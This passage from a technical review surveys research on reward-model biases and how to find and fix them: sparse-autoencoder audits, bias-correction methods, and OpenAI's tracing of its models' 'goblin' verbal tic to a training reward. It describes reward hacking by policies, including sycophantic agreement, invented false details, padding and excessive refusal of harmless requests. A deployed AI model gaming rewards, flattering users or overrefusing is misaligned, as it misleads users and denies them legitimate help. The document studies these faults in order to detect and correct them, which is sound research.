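The order of the options in a question can also affect a reward model's accuracy. When the prompt listed the possible answers in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on school mathematics was 24.3 points higher with the correct option first than with it last. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the difference was zero. The response is identical in both orders, so a developer who looks at the increments for only one order cannot notice the problem.

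Fein and colleagues also looked for a preference for the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how probable each response was under that model compared with the others, and correlated this with the reward model's score. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Across all ten language models, the average size of the correlation was only about 0.1.

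It is unclear how much of this is a fault, since text that resembles a capable model's writing may also be better. Any style bias would probably appear as very small score changes at many tokens, because no single word makes a text sound like Qwen. These changes could add up to a noticeable bonus without any one word looking suspicious to a reader.

### Correcting a bias inside the network

Once they had measured these biases, Fein and colleagues tried to remove them without retraining. They collected the network's last-layer internal state at the end of responses with a property, such as hedging, and of matching responses without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. They then remove the part of each internal state $h$ that lies along this direction before the scoring layer uses it:

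$$h_{null} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This worked well for hedging. The average penalty for a hedged correct answer was 9 to 31 percentage points before the correction, depending on the model, and -4 to 2 afterwards. The method also reduced most of the length biases in the table. The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the hedging correction did not change it.

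The correction did not work for agreement with the user. On school mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B followed wrong suggestions 88.7% of the time after the correction, up from 75.6%. On questions that it would otherwise get wrong, it accepted 27.6% of correct suggestions, down from 96.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the network's response to user agreement overlaps with useful information about the answer, so one direction can't separate them.

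A developer who finds a fault from the increments may not be able to correct it easily. If the score rises when a response agrees with the user, for example, the rise may be hard to remove, and some of it may be legitimate.

### A length correction that passed its audit

A correction that seems to work may still fail when developers use the reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested an earlier method that estimates how scores vary with length across a set of responses and subtracts that trend. They used five reward models and 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, with 64 responses to each prompt. The correction succeeded when measured over all the responses together, reducing the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

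Best-of-N sampling, however, chooses among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models tended to score shorter responses higher after the correction, and in three of them the correlation between length and score was stronger than before. On school mathematics, all five corrected models tended to score longer responses higher, and the length bias of the four newer ones was stronger than before. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy in choosing the best of 64 solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after the correction.

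A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose essays average 500 words and score about 5, short factual answers average 50 words and score about 1, and length has no effect among responses to the same prompt. Over the whole set, 450 extra words go with 4 extra points. Subtracting this trend introduces a length bias, because a 600-word essay now scores about 0.9 points less than a 500-word essay on the same question, although the reward model gave them the same score.

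A developer could make the same mistake with increments by estimating their usual range from all kinds of prompts together. An increment might then look odd only because essays and factual answers have different patterns. Comparing responses to the same prompt would avoid this.

The correction by Fein and colleagues did better in this test. It reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.10 to 0.04. According to a judge that adjusts for length, four of the five reward models chose better responses after the correction. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the judge preferred the corrected model's choices only 46% of the time.

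Lamparth and colleagues also trained a policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus a penalty for each token. As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest setting, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

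Their explanation is that features such as length and confidence are correlated, so when a developer stops a policy from exploiting one, training pushes it towards another. For example, hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it further when the reward model already gives it low scores. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere. The proof uses four policies with different starting points and identical results on the test set, and the correction has a different outcome for each.

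A developer who used increments to find a fault and then corrected it would therefore have to train a policy, or at least run best-of-N sampling, and check the responses for new problems. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none reported enough to show that the bias had gone and not moved to another feature.

### Searching for biases nobody has named

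All of these tests start with a suspected bias, such as a preference for long answers. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automate the search for biases to test. They show a language model several responses to a prompt, along with the reward model's scores, and ask which features the higher-scoring responses share. Other language models then rewrite responses to add or remove each proposed feature while changing as little else as possible.

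A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's average score and the judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the version without it. The search keeps the most promising features, uses a language model to generate variations on them, and repeats the test. In the final test, Wang and colleagues use rewriting models from three companies, so that one model's quirks are less likely to explain the result.

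A search for biases in Skywork-Llama-8B, which then led RewardBench 2, used prompts on 20 topics. Of the 17 candidate biases that reached the final test, 10 passed. A typo in one sampled response prompted tests of spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces. The reward model penalized the first two, but on questions about political opinions, putting three spaces between words raised the score by 0.41 on average. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

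The search also found that the reward model could favour invented evidence. For prompts about plausible events that never happened, one candidate was adding a short, unsourced quotation attributed to an official. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader candidate of their own, adding specific false details about the event. This raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with false details only 16% of the time.

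The false details might appear in the token-by-token increments as a clear gain over one sentence. A reader who knew the event was fictional would see the problem at once, but others might think the reward model was rewarding a specific, well-supported answer until they checked the facts.

The extra spaces are a harder case, although the pattern is simple. Even a perfect predictor would add most of the bonus at the first few gaps, because the rest of the unusual spacing is easy to predict after that. A real coherent model learns its prefix scores from responses that rarely contain triple spaces, so it may not predict the bonus at all. The bonus could then appear only at the end token, with no sign that spacing caused it.

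Wang and colleagues found that, on a broad mixture of prompts, the reward model favoured bold text but none of the six other formatting features they tested. On requests for how-to guides, it also favoured lists. Gains at the markers for bold text or list items would be easy to locate, but a gain at a numbered list isn't necessarily a fault, because the list may well make the instructions better.

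Such preferences can affect a policy's writing. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes training two language models on preference pairs labeled by an uncorrected reward model. In the examples shown, the trained models wrote longer responses with more bold text and paragraph breaks.

Wang and colleagues also tested the search on artificial biases they had injected, and report that this confirmed its ability to find existing biases. The search needs only the final scores, so it works with an ordinary reward model. Increments might make it more efficient by showing the language model which parts of a response gained points, which it now has to infer from the complete responses.

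### Every token as a one-word answer

The audits so far mostly concern style. The most relevant safety evidence about individual words comes from Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, computer code and emoji.

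One small model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores, around 4 points, to forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope". Slurs, words for killers and sexual violence, and Hitler's name were among its lowest, scoring below -9. Most of these are terrible answers to the question, so a developer would want them to score low. But the list also included "pathologist" and a plural noun for Black people. These two words had the same score, only slightly above that of "killers".

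The rankings varied greatly between reward models, even those from the same developer. They also depended on the wording of the question. When the question asked for the greatest thing, the scores distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, and a negatively worded question reversed this. The models also overvalued common tokens, so a word can score lower just because it is unusual.

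Christian and colleagues extended the search to answers of several tokens. There are too many combinations to test, so they used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses the network's gradients to suggest token replacements that would raise or lower the score. They found similar biases in these longer answers, including low scores for references to gay people, Black people and Jews. They suggest that training for harmlessness may have caused these low scores. If abusive text about a group is common in the rejected responses, for example, a reward model could learn to penalize the group's name. They did not trace the low scores to particular training pairs.

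### Why a one-word score is not an increment

Such a ranking does not give the increment to expect from each word. The one-word score is a final score for a complete response, while an increment depends on the text before the token and on what is likely to follow.

The word "The" is useless as a complete answer to any question and should score badly. When it is the first word of a longer answer, though, it gives almost no evidence of how good that answer will be, so its increment should be close to zero, apart from the score expected for any answer to the prompt.

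Context can greatly change a word's score. Hitler's name is an appalling answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, but the correct answer to a question about who led Germany in 1940. In a history essay that reads "Germany's leader in 1940 was Adolf", the next word is almost certain, so a coherent model's score should barely change when it is added, even if that word has one of the lowest one-word scores in the vocabulary.

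The ranking is more useful for finding possible faults to test. If a reward model gives an unexpectedly low score to the name of a religious group as a one-word answer, a developer can put the name into complete, harmless responses and check whether their final scores also fall.

### When a low score is itself the fault

Nikulkov's prediction that a safety-focused reward model should take points off unsafe content is hard to apply to single words. Slurs appear in racist messages, but they may also appear in a historian's quotation of such a message, a moderator's explanation of why it breaks the rules, or a victim's account of receiving it. A script that checks for a negative increment at every slur would pass a reward model that penalized all of these texts equally, even though that model would teach a policy to avoid legitimate subjects.

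Word order is a further complication, because a response may quote the abusive message before condemning it. As with the cake recipe that opened like instructions for something dangerous, a drop at the quotation may be an accurate prediction, and the score should recover once the response makes clear that it is condemning the message. A developer can learn little from a drop at the slur until they have read the increments through to the end of the condemnation.

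Increments are more promising for ordinary group names. "Jews have lived in Prague for a thousand years" is not abusive, so most readers would be alarmed if the score fell sharply at the first word. They could then replace "Jews" with the names of other groups for which the sentence is equally true, and compare the final scores. The unexpected increment would then have led to a useful test, as Nikulkov suggests.

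But the increment could disappear if the user's question already contains the name. Nearly every answer to a question about the Jewish history of Prague will mention Jews, so the prefix scores will account for any penalty before the word appears. A penalty might then show up only as a gain for an answer that avoided the word, and a developer would have to collect such answers to see it.

*UNMASK* (2026) searches labeled text for features that predict the label too well. In the safety section of RewardBench 2, the strongest feature it found was an apologetic refusal. Every response with this feature was a preferred response, and the odds of being preferred were 161 times higher with it than without it. A reward model could therefore do well on these examples by rewarding apologies, without recognizing what was dangerous about the request.

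This weakness in the benchmark doesn't show that any particular reward model takes the shortcut. Increments alone wouldn't show whether one does either, because a developer would expect a sound model's score to rise at "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" when the request is dangerous. It would be more informative to remove the apology from a good refusal, or put an apology in front of harmful instructions, and compare the final scores.

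### Omissions and inherited preferences

A response can also be unsafe because of something it leaves out. For example, it might explain how to take a medicine without mentioning that the medicine is dangerous with alcohol. The warning could still come until the response ends, so a sound, coherent reward model should hold back some of the penalty for omitting it until the end token. If the model gives the warning no weight, the score stays flat. Only a reader who knows that the warning should be there can notice this fault. That reader can then add the warning to the response and check whether the score rises.

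Other preferences may not come from the preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a follow-up to the study of one-word answers, compared reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma. The Llama-based models tended to favour words about agency (a person's own goals and ability to act), while the Gemma-based ones tended to favour words about communion (connection with other people). The language models already differed in the same way before reward training, both in the probabilities they gave to words and in an implicit reward calculated from those probabilities.

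This limits what a developer can learn by comparing two reward models. If both started from Llama, they may share the preference, and their increments will agree. If one started from Gemma, their increments may differ at a word such as "freedom" even if both were trained on identical data. The developer could then check every label in the preference pairs without finding an error.

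## Attribution inside the reward model

When the score jumps at "Great question!", a developer knows where to look but not what caused the jump. The reward model may have responded to the praise, the exclamation mark or the informal tone, or it may have predicted that answers with this opening tend to be good. To separate these possibilities, researchers use the network's internal activations to split the score by property instead of by token position.

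### The score as a weighted sum

Most reward models end with the same simple step. By the last token, the network has condensed the prompt and response into an internal state, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The scoring layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h + b$$

Here $h$ is the internal state at the last token, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. A reward model is easier to analyze than a language model because it has one output and one list of weights, while a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

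The individual numbers in $h$ rarely mean anything to a person, so researchers often rewrite them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ from the few that are not. Each feature has an activation $a_i$, which varies from text to text, and a fixed direction $u_i$. If the decoder rebuilds $h$ well, the score splits into

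$$r(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\,(w^\top u_i) + \text{constant}$$

The term $w^\top u_i$ is the feature's alignment with the reward weights. A feature's direct contribution to the score is its activation times its alignment. Here is the answer "Great question! Paris." again, with invented numbers:

| Feature | Activation | Alignment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
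| Correct answer | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Very short answer | 1.0 | -0.2 | -0.2 |
| Constant | | | 0.2 |

The total is again 2.2. The increments placed 1.3 points in the opening, and this table attributes 1.0 point to praise. These figures can differ because the opening can change the score for several reasons and praise can occur anywhere in the response.

The table also works with an ordinary reward model, since it requires only the state from which the final score is computed. But it doesn't give token positions, so a developer who learned that praise had raised the score of a 500-token response would still have to find the praise.

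### Reading the score layer by layer

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for this kind of analysis. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's internal state separately. Both add their output to that state, so the final state is the sum of these outputs, and multiplying each output by $w$ gives that component's direct contribution to the score. The network rescales the state just before scoring, so the contributions add up exactly to the score only if we treat the rescaling factor as fixed.

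The library's "Reward Lens" applies the reward weights to the last token's state after every layer. This shows how the score for the complete text develops from layer to layer, unlike prefix scores, which show how the score changes as the text gets longer.

Nadaf tested two released reward models with 8 billion parameters each, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, on about 695 preference pairs. For each pair, Nadaf recorded how far through the layers the reward gap between the two responses first reached half its final size. In the Skywork model this happened about 90% of the way through, whether the pairs concerned helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM the averages ranged from 64% to 78% and varied much more from pair to pair.

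Earlier layers of the Skywork model may already represent the preference in a direction that the final weights don't pick up, so the late figure doesn't prove that the model computes the preference late. ArmoRM scores 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt. The library instead uses the average of the 19 sets of weights, so its calculation differs from the one that produces the actual score.

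### A large contribution with little effect

A component can contribute a lot to the score without being the reason for a preference. To measure a component's effect, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred response, replaced the component's output with its output for the rejected response, and recorded how much the score changed. This method is called activation patching.

The components ranked differently by direct contribution than by effect. For one helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, the last three MLPs made the largest direct contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but the late MLPs had almost no effect. The first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention step (6.09) had the largest effects. Across all 64 components, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was -0.256 for the Skywork model and -0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

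Part of this gap is unavoidable. If an early component detects flattery and later ones use that information to adjust the score, the early component contributes little directly but has a large effect. Replacing its output also feeds much of the rejected response into every later layer, so a large change in score is unsurprising.

Nadaf attributes the small effects of late MLPs to redundancy, meaning that other components make up for a missing one. This can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no component comes after it. Replacing its output at the last token should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. An effect near zero could mean that the MLP contributed about 5.60 points to both, in which case it doesn't explain the preference. It could also mean that the responses had different lengths and the replacement missed the last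 token.

Nadaf acknowledges that these correlations come from only one pair per quality, with three qualities tested in each model, so the exact figures mean little. The warning still applies to features. A large direct contribution from a feature, like a large increment, only suggests a hypothesis to test.

### What else reward-lens tested, and what it only proposes

The library includes tests for common biases. The Skywork model scored confident answers lower than their counterparts and ArmoRM scored them higher, but Nadaf used only two pairs. Nadaf describes the small test sets as diagnostic and recommends that users supply their own. Fein and colleagues used far more questions and found a strong preference for confident wording in a newer Skywork model.

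Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts by comparing internal states for contrasting texts, then added varying amounts of each direction to the state and measured the score. In the Skywork model the score rose in a straight line for all six, and each slope was about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with the reward weights. We would expect this if the addition happened so late that the network did little further processing. The straight line would then follow from the formula for the score, which makes it weaker causal evidence than it appears. The results are also hard to interpret because adding "confidence" and adding "hedging" both raised the score, although the two are near opposites, and the same model had penalized confidence in the two-pair test.

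The library can train a sparse autoencoder and list features by their alignment with the reward weights, but Nadaf had not run this analysis and names it as the next priority. Other proposals, also untested, include running the checks during training to raise an alarm when a bias changes direction, and removing a suspect concept from the reward weights. The most relevant of them is to leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, predict from the library's measurements that a policy will exploit it, and then train the policy to test the prediction.

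### Searching features without examples of hacking

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so in principle it can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated. In an early, informal experiment, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. They took the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score gaps and used gradients to shortlist 300 of the 32,000 features in a layer. They then removed the shortlisted features one at a time and rescored the responses.

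Some of the preferences the researchers found were clearly undesirable. The reward model penalized web addresses so heavily that an answer with an invented address scored below an unrelated fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did telling the user "You're right" and "I stand corrected". The researchers confirmed these preferences by editing prompts and responses. Removing the matching features usually closed only part of the score gap, so other features must have accounted for the rest. The researchers found no working explanation for features that responded to film titles and famous names.

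A reader asked whether this method works better than reading high-scoring responses, guessing what they share and testing the guess with edits. The experiment did not compare the two. The researcher doubted that the current version would be better for searching a large dataset, but argued that features help with a single puzzling response. Features can also show when an edit changes too much. For example, someone who shortens a response to test for length bias may accidentally delete its final full stop, which may also affect the score.

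Another reader counted phrases in the training data and found the likely source of several preferences, especially the one against web addresses. The reader also found many pairs in which following the preference would mean picking the wrong response. Nikulkov's suggestion calls for this kind of tracing from a strange score to its cause in the data, though the reader started from features rather than increments.

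### A reward model made of features

Adding a sparse autoencoder to a finished reward model always leaves some error, because the decoder doesn't rebuild the internal state perfectly. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid this by making the features part of the reward model. They train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discard all later layers, and train a scoring layer directly on the feature activations. The score is then exactly

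$$r(x,y) = \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the last token and $w_i$ its learned weight. In the 8-billion-parameter version, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active at once, so a developer can list every contribution to a score.

GPT-4o writes a description of each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations, programming and other technical material. It affects the reward model's comparison of two responses only if one activates it more strongly, because equal contributions cancel. If the prompt is a mathematical problem, both responses will probably activate the feature, so the positive weight isn't necessarily an unfair bonus for technical subjects.

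The descriptions are also broad. "Technical or analytical contexts" could cover both sound reasoning and text that merely looks technical, and a developer needs to tell the two apart.

### From features back to preference pairs

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, go a step further and use features to rank the training data. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety preference pairs and then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the internal states. For each feature they added up its activations over all preferred responses, $h_i^+$, and over all rejected ones, $h_i^-$, and computed

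$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average total activation of a feature. The constant keeps features that are hardly ever active from getting extreme values. If a feature's total is 300 in preferred responses and 100 in rejected ones, and $C$ is 100, its value is 0.4.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how relevant the top features were to safety and kept the 32 rated highest. They then used these features to give each preference pair a value based on how much safer the preferred response looked than the rejected one. Swapping the labels of a few pairs with the highest values made a newly trained reward model much worse on safety but had little effect on chat. Discarding pairs with the lowest values improved safety results.

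In a pair with a very low value, the rejected response looks safer, so the label may be wrong. Among these studies, this is the most direct link between internal features and faulty training data. But better results after discarding pairs don't show that their labels were wrong, because the pairs might have been labeled correctly but unhelpful for learning about safety. Checking a sample by hand would answer this. The features also come from a reward model trained on the same labels, so a mistake repeated throughout the data could become part of the standard for judging each pair.

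The rating step would hinder a search for unknown faults. Shi and colleagues use it to remove features that separate preferred from rejected responses but have nothing to do with safety, and those are the features someone looking for spurious ones would want to see. If preferred responses often open with an apology, a feature for apologies might rank highly, and GPT-4o would have to classify it as a safety feature or a shortcut.

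A ranking like this can also mislead in the opposite way. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares internal activations for 1,000 solutions with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards. The high-reward solutions were also longer, so a feature that is more active in them might respond to length, or to whether a solution reached its end, rather than to good reasoning. To tell these apart, a developer would need to compare solutions of similar length and completeness.

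Features that matter only on rare prompts are also easy to miss, because their totals across examples will be small. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes searching for parts of a reward model that specialize in rare inputs, but reports no experiments.

### Starting from mistakes that scored well

The search becomes much easier if a developer already has examples of hacking. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. In one example, the reward model gives a score of 0.973 to a step that requires a number to be both at least 5 and at most -5, which is impossible.

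They trained sparse autoencoders on solutions totaling over 190,000 steps and labeled a set of steps by hand. A step counted as hacked if it was wrong but scored highly, and as normal otherwise. For each feature they ran a t-test, which compares the difference between the two groups' average activations with the variation in activation, and kept features with a t-value above 4 or below -4. They then replaced each selected feature's activation with each of a range of values typical of the dataset, scored the step each time, and took a weighted average of the scores, so the feature could no longer give one step an advantage over another.

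Using the adjusted scores to choose among solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. The adjustment lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed those of normal steps. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect on either group.

The random control shows that the selected features affect the score, but not that they are all spurious. The normal group contains correct steps as well as wrong steps that scored badly, so a feature could stand out because it is associated with high scores or with wrong mathematics. Comparing hacked steps with correct steps that scored equally well would help separate these explanations. The search also covers roughly 30,000 features in a layer, so about two would pass the threshold by chance even if none were related to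 hacking.

The effect of 0.04 is also small. Subtracting it from 0.973 leaves the impossible step with a score of about 0.93. This can change which of several similar solutions scores highest, but most of the undeserved score remains.

Song and colleagues needed to know which steps were wrong, but not why the reward model scored them highly, so their method could find an unknown cause of a known problem. A person can check each step of a mathematical solution, but essays and advice have no comparable standard for checking them.

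### IR³ and the reconstructed reward

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a new reward network on the policy's responses, without examining the inside of the original reward model. The network learns to pick out a response the policy wrote after reinforcement learning from a group that also contains four it wrote before. A high score from this network means that a response resembles what training taught the policy to write.

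The reconstruction was fairly accurate, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.89 with the original score for five reward models. But it can contain errors of its own, and it can't reveal a fault in the original reward model that the policy never exploited. It may also give points for real improvements and harmless changes in style, much like the log-probability ratios described earlier.

Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the last internal state of the new network. Besides the usual reconstruction error, they penalize errors that would change the score, so that the features' contributions add up to nearly the right total. They then compare each feature's average contribution on known hacked responses, $\bar{H}_i$, with its usual mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

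$$H_i = \frac{\bar{H}_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The method flags a feature if $H_i$ is above 2 and its average contribution on the hacked responses is positive. Suppose a feature for repeating the question normally contributes 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If it contributes 0.25 points on hacked responses, its $H_i$ is 3 and the method flags it. A feature for correct answers may contribute far more without being flagged, as long as its contribution on hacked responses is close to its usual level.

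For a policy that had learned to write overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o's descriptions of them fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and lists used as padding. Ranking responses by the total contribution of the flagged features placed a hacked response above a normal one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple rule based on length. For excessive caution, the figures were 86% for the features and 63% for a simple rule.

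The gain over the length rule is modest, but the features can help explain why answers are too long, which a word count can't. For example, they might show a developer that half the excess is repetition. Beigi and colleagues also retrained policies with a penalty on the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly.

The paper says the method discovered these patterns without being told what to look for. The method didn't have the four descriptions in advance, but it did need examples of each kind of hacking. The paper estimates that it needs 100 to 500 labeled examples and acknowledges that this limits its use against hacking nobody anticipated.

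### HARVE's style and remainder

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) requires the most specific knowledge. The team built 1,203 pairs of responses, each with one good response and one containing a particular flaw, such as invented authority, a missing step in an argument or a deleted caveat. Lawyers helped prepare the legal and policy questions, and GPT-5-mini rewrote the good answers to add flaws while keeping length and structure nearly the same. Some reward models did very badly on certain flaws, and one preferred the answer with its caveats intact only 21% of the time.

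For each flaw, Liu and colleagues take the training pairs on which the reward model preferred the flawed response. They average the difference in internal state between the flawed and good responses, which gives a "hacking direction". They combine the directions for the three or four flaws on which a model did worst, and subtract the matching part of the reward weights:

$$w_{new} = w - \alpha P w$$

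$P$ picks out the part of $w$ that lies along the hacking directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With one direction and a strength of 1, the edit gives the same scores as removing that direction from the internal state, as Fein and colleagues did. HARVE used strengths from 1.1 to 2.5 across its eight reward models. At 2.5, the edited model penalizes movement along a hacking direction 1.5 times as strongly as the original rewarded it.

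This raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 21.1 percentage points on average. Accuracy on the other flaws fell for three of the eight reward models, by 0.4 to 1.9 points, in Liu and colleagues' detailed results, although they say it improved for all eight. They did not train a policy with the edited models, so the hacking could still move to another feature, as it did in Lamparth and colleagues' study of length corrections.

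To find out what the directions represented, they estimated a style direction by comparing the longest and shortest quarters of the good responses. They then split each hacking direction into the part along this style direction and the remainder, and tried removing each:

| What they removed from the reward weights | Targeted flaws | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Style direction | -0.8 points | +0.1 points |
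| Remainder | +5.3 points | +0.7 points |
| Whole hacking direction | +16.7 points | +2.1 points |

The style edit had little effect on average, although individual models' results on the targeted flaws ranged from a loss of 15.4 points to a gain of 8.6. The flawed responses in the legal and policy pairs were written to match the good ones in length and register, so there were fewer style differences to exploit than in ordinary data.

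Liu and colleagues conclude from the last row that hacking arises from directions that interact, because removing the whole direction helped far more than the two separate edits combined. A simpler possible explanation is that the edits' effects on the score add up, but accuracy changes only when the good response overtakes the flawed one. Suppose the flawed response leads by 1 point, and removing either part reduces its lead by 0.6. Neither edit alone changes the winner, but together they put the good response ahead by 0.2. Comparing the average score gaps after each edit would help to decide between the two explanations.

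The split suggests that removing an obvious style bias may leave most of a fault in place. But HARVE can only be used to look for a flaw after someone has thought of it and written examples. It also learns from few examples, roughly 20 training pairs per legal or policy flaw before discarding those the reward model already got right.

### Splitting an increment into features

Increments and features could be combined with very little extra mathematics. The same scoring layer produces the score at every token, so the change from one token to the next also splits into features:

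$$d_k \approx \sum_i \big(a_{i,k} - a_{i,k-1}\big)\,(w^\top u_i)$$

Here $a_{i,k}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $k$. In the capital-of-France example, the score rose by 0.5 at "question". This rise could combine a gain of 0.6 from a feature for praise with a loss of 0.1 from a feature for informal language. The developer would then know where the score changed and which property might be responsible.

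The combination could also help explain why the score drops at a particular token, which increments alone can't show. When the score drops at a comma, the reward model may be penalizing the comma itself, or it may be correctly predicting a mistake later in the solution. A feature that responds to commas everywhere would suggest the first explanation, and one that responds to many different signs of a coming mistake would suggest the second.

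This would work only with a coherent reward model, since features can't give meaning to arbitrary prefix scores. The reconstruction would also have to be very accurate, because an error that hardly matters in a final score could hide most of the small change in score between two tokens. Beigi and colleagues' extra penalty might reduce this error.

Zhang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder only on the last token of each sentence, because they wanted features that describe whole passages rather than single words. Such features would be better for explaining how the score changes over a sentence than how it changes at one token.

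None of these studies splits a coherent reward model's increments into features to look for faults. *SAEPO* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to train a policy with separate signals for each token, not to check a reward model. Song and colleagues come closest, because their reward models score each step and their method identifies features behind a step's undeserved score. But they found the bad steps by checking the mathematics, so their results don't show whether an unexpected score change would have revealed the same steps.

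## Evidence from training runs and preference data

A policy can exploit a faulty reward for months before anyone examines the reward. Developers then have to trace the odd behaviour back to the reward that encouraged it, and from there to the training data. OpenAI has described one such search in detail.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit did not show up as a drop in test results or a jump in any training metric. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch,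 and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response there as elsewhere.

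The instructions alone might have explained this, so OpenAI also looked at training. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses its models had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

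OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. Some of the models' responses then went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and this reinforced the habit. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

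OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention the creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's news report *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

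This reward fault was tied to particular words, in models that millions of people used. OpenAI found it by comparing the scores of whole responses, after people had already noticed the words. The comparison doesn't establish that the word "goblin" itself raised the scores, because a response with a goblin in it may be more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Swapping "goblin" for a plainer word and scoring the response again would separate the two effects, but OpenAI reports no such test and doesn't give the size of the score difference.

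### What increments might have added

OpenAI doesn't explain how it computed the Nerdy reward. If a language model wrote out a grade for each response, there were no prefix scores to subtract. If the reward instead came from a coherent reward model, OpenAI could have averaged the increment for every word across its training runs and looked at the words with the highest averages.

Such a list can reveal effects that are invisible in a single response, even if nobody suspected them beforehand. If "goblin" added 0.1 points on average and increments typically varied by 0.24 points, as in Nikulkov's coherent Llama model, one occurrence would not reveal the effect. Over 400 occurrences, the error in the average would shrink to about 0.012 points, and the word would stand out among tens of thousands of others.

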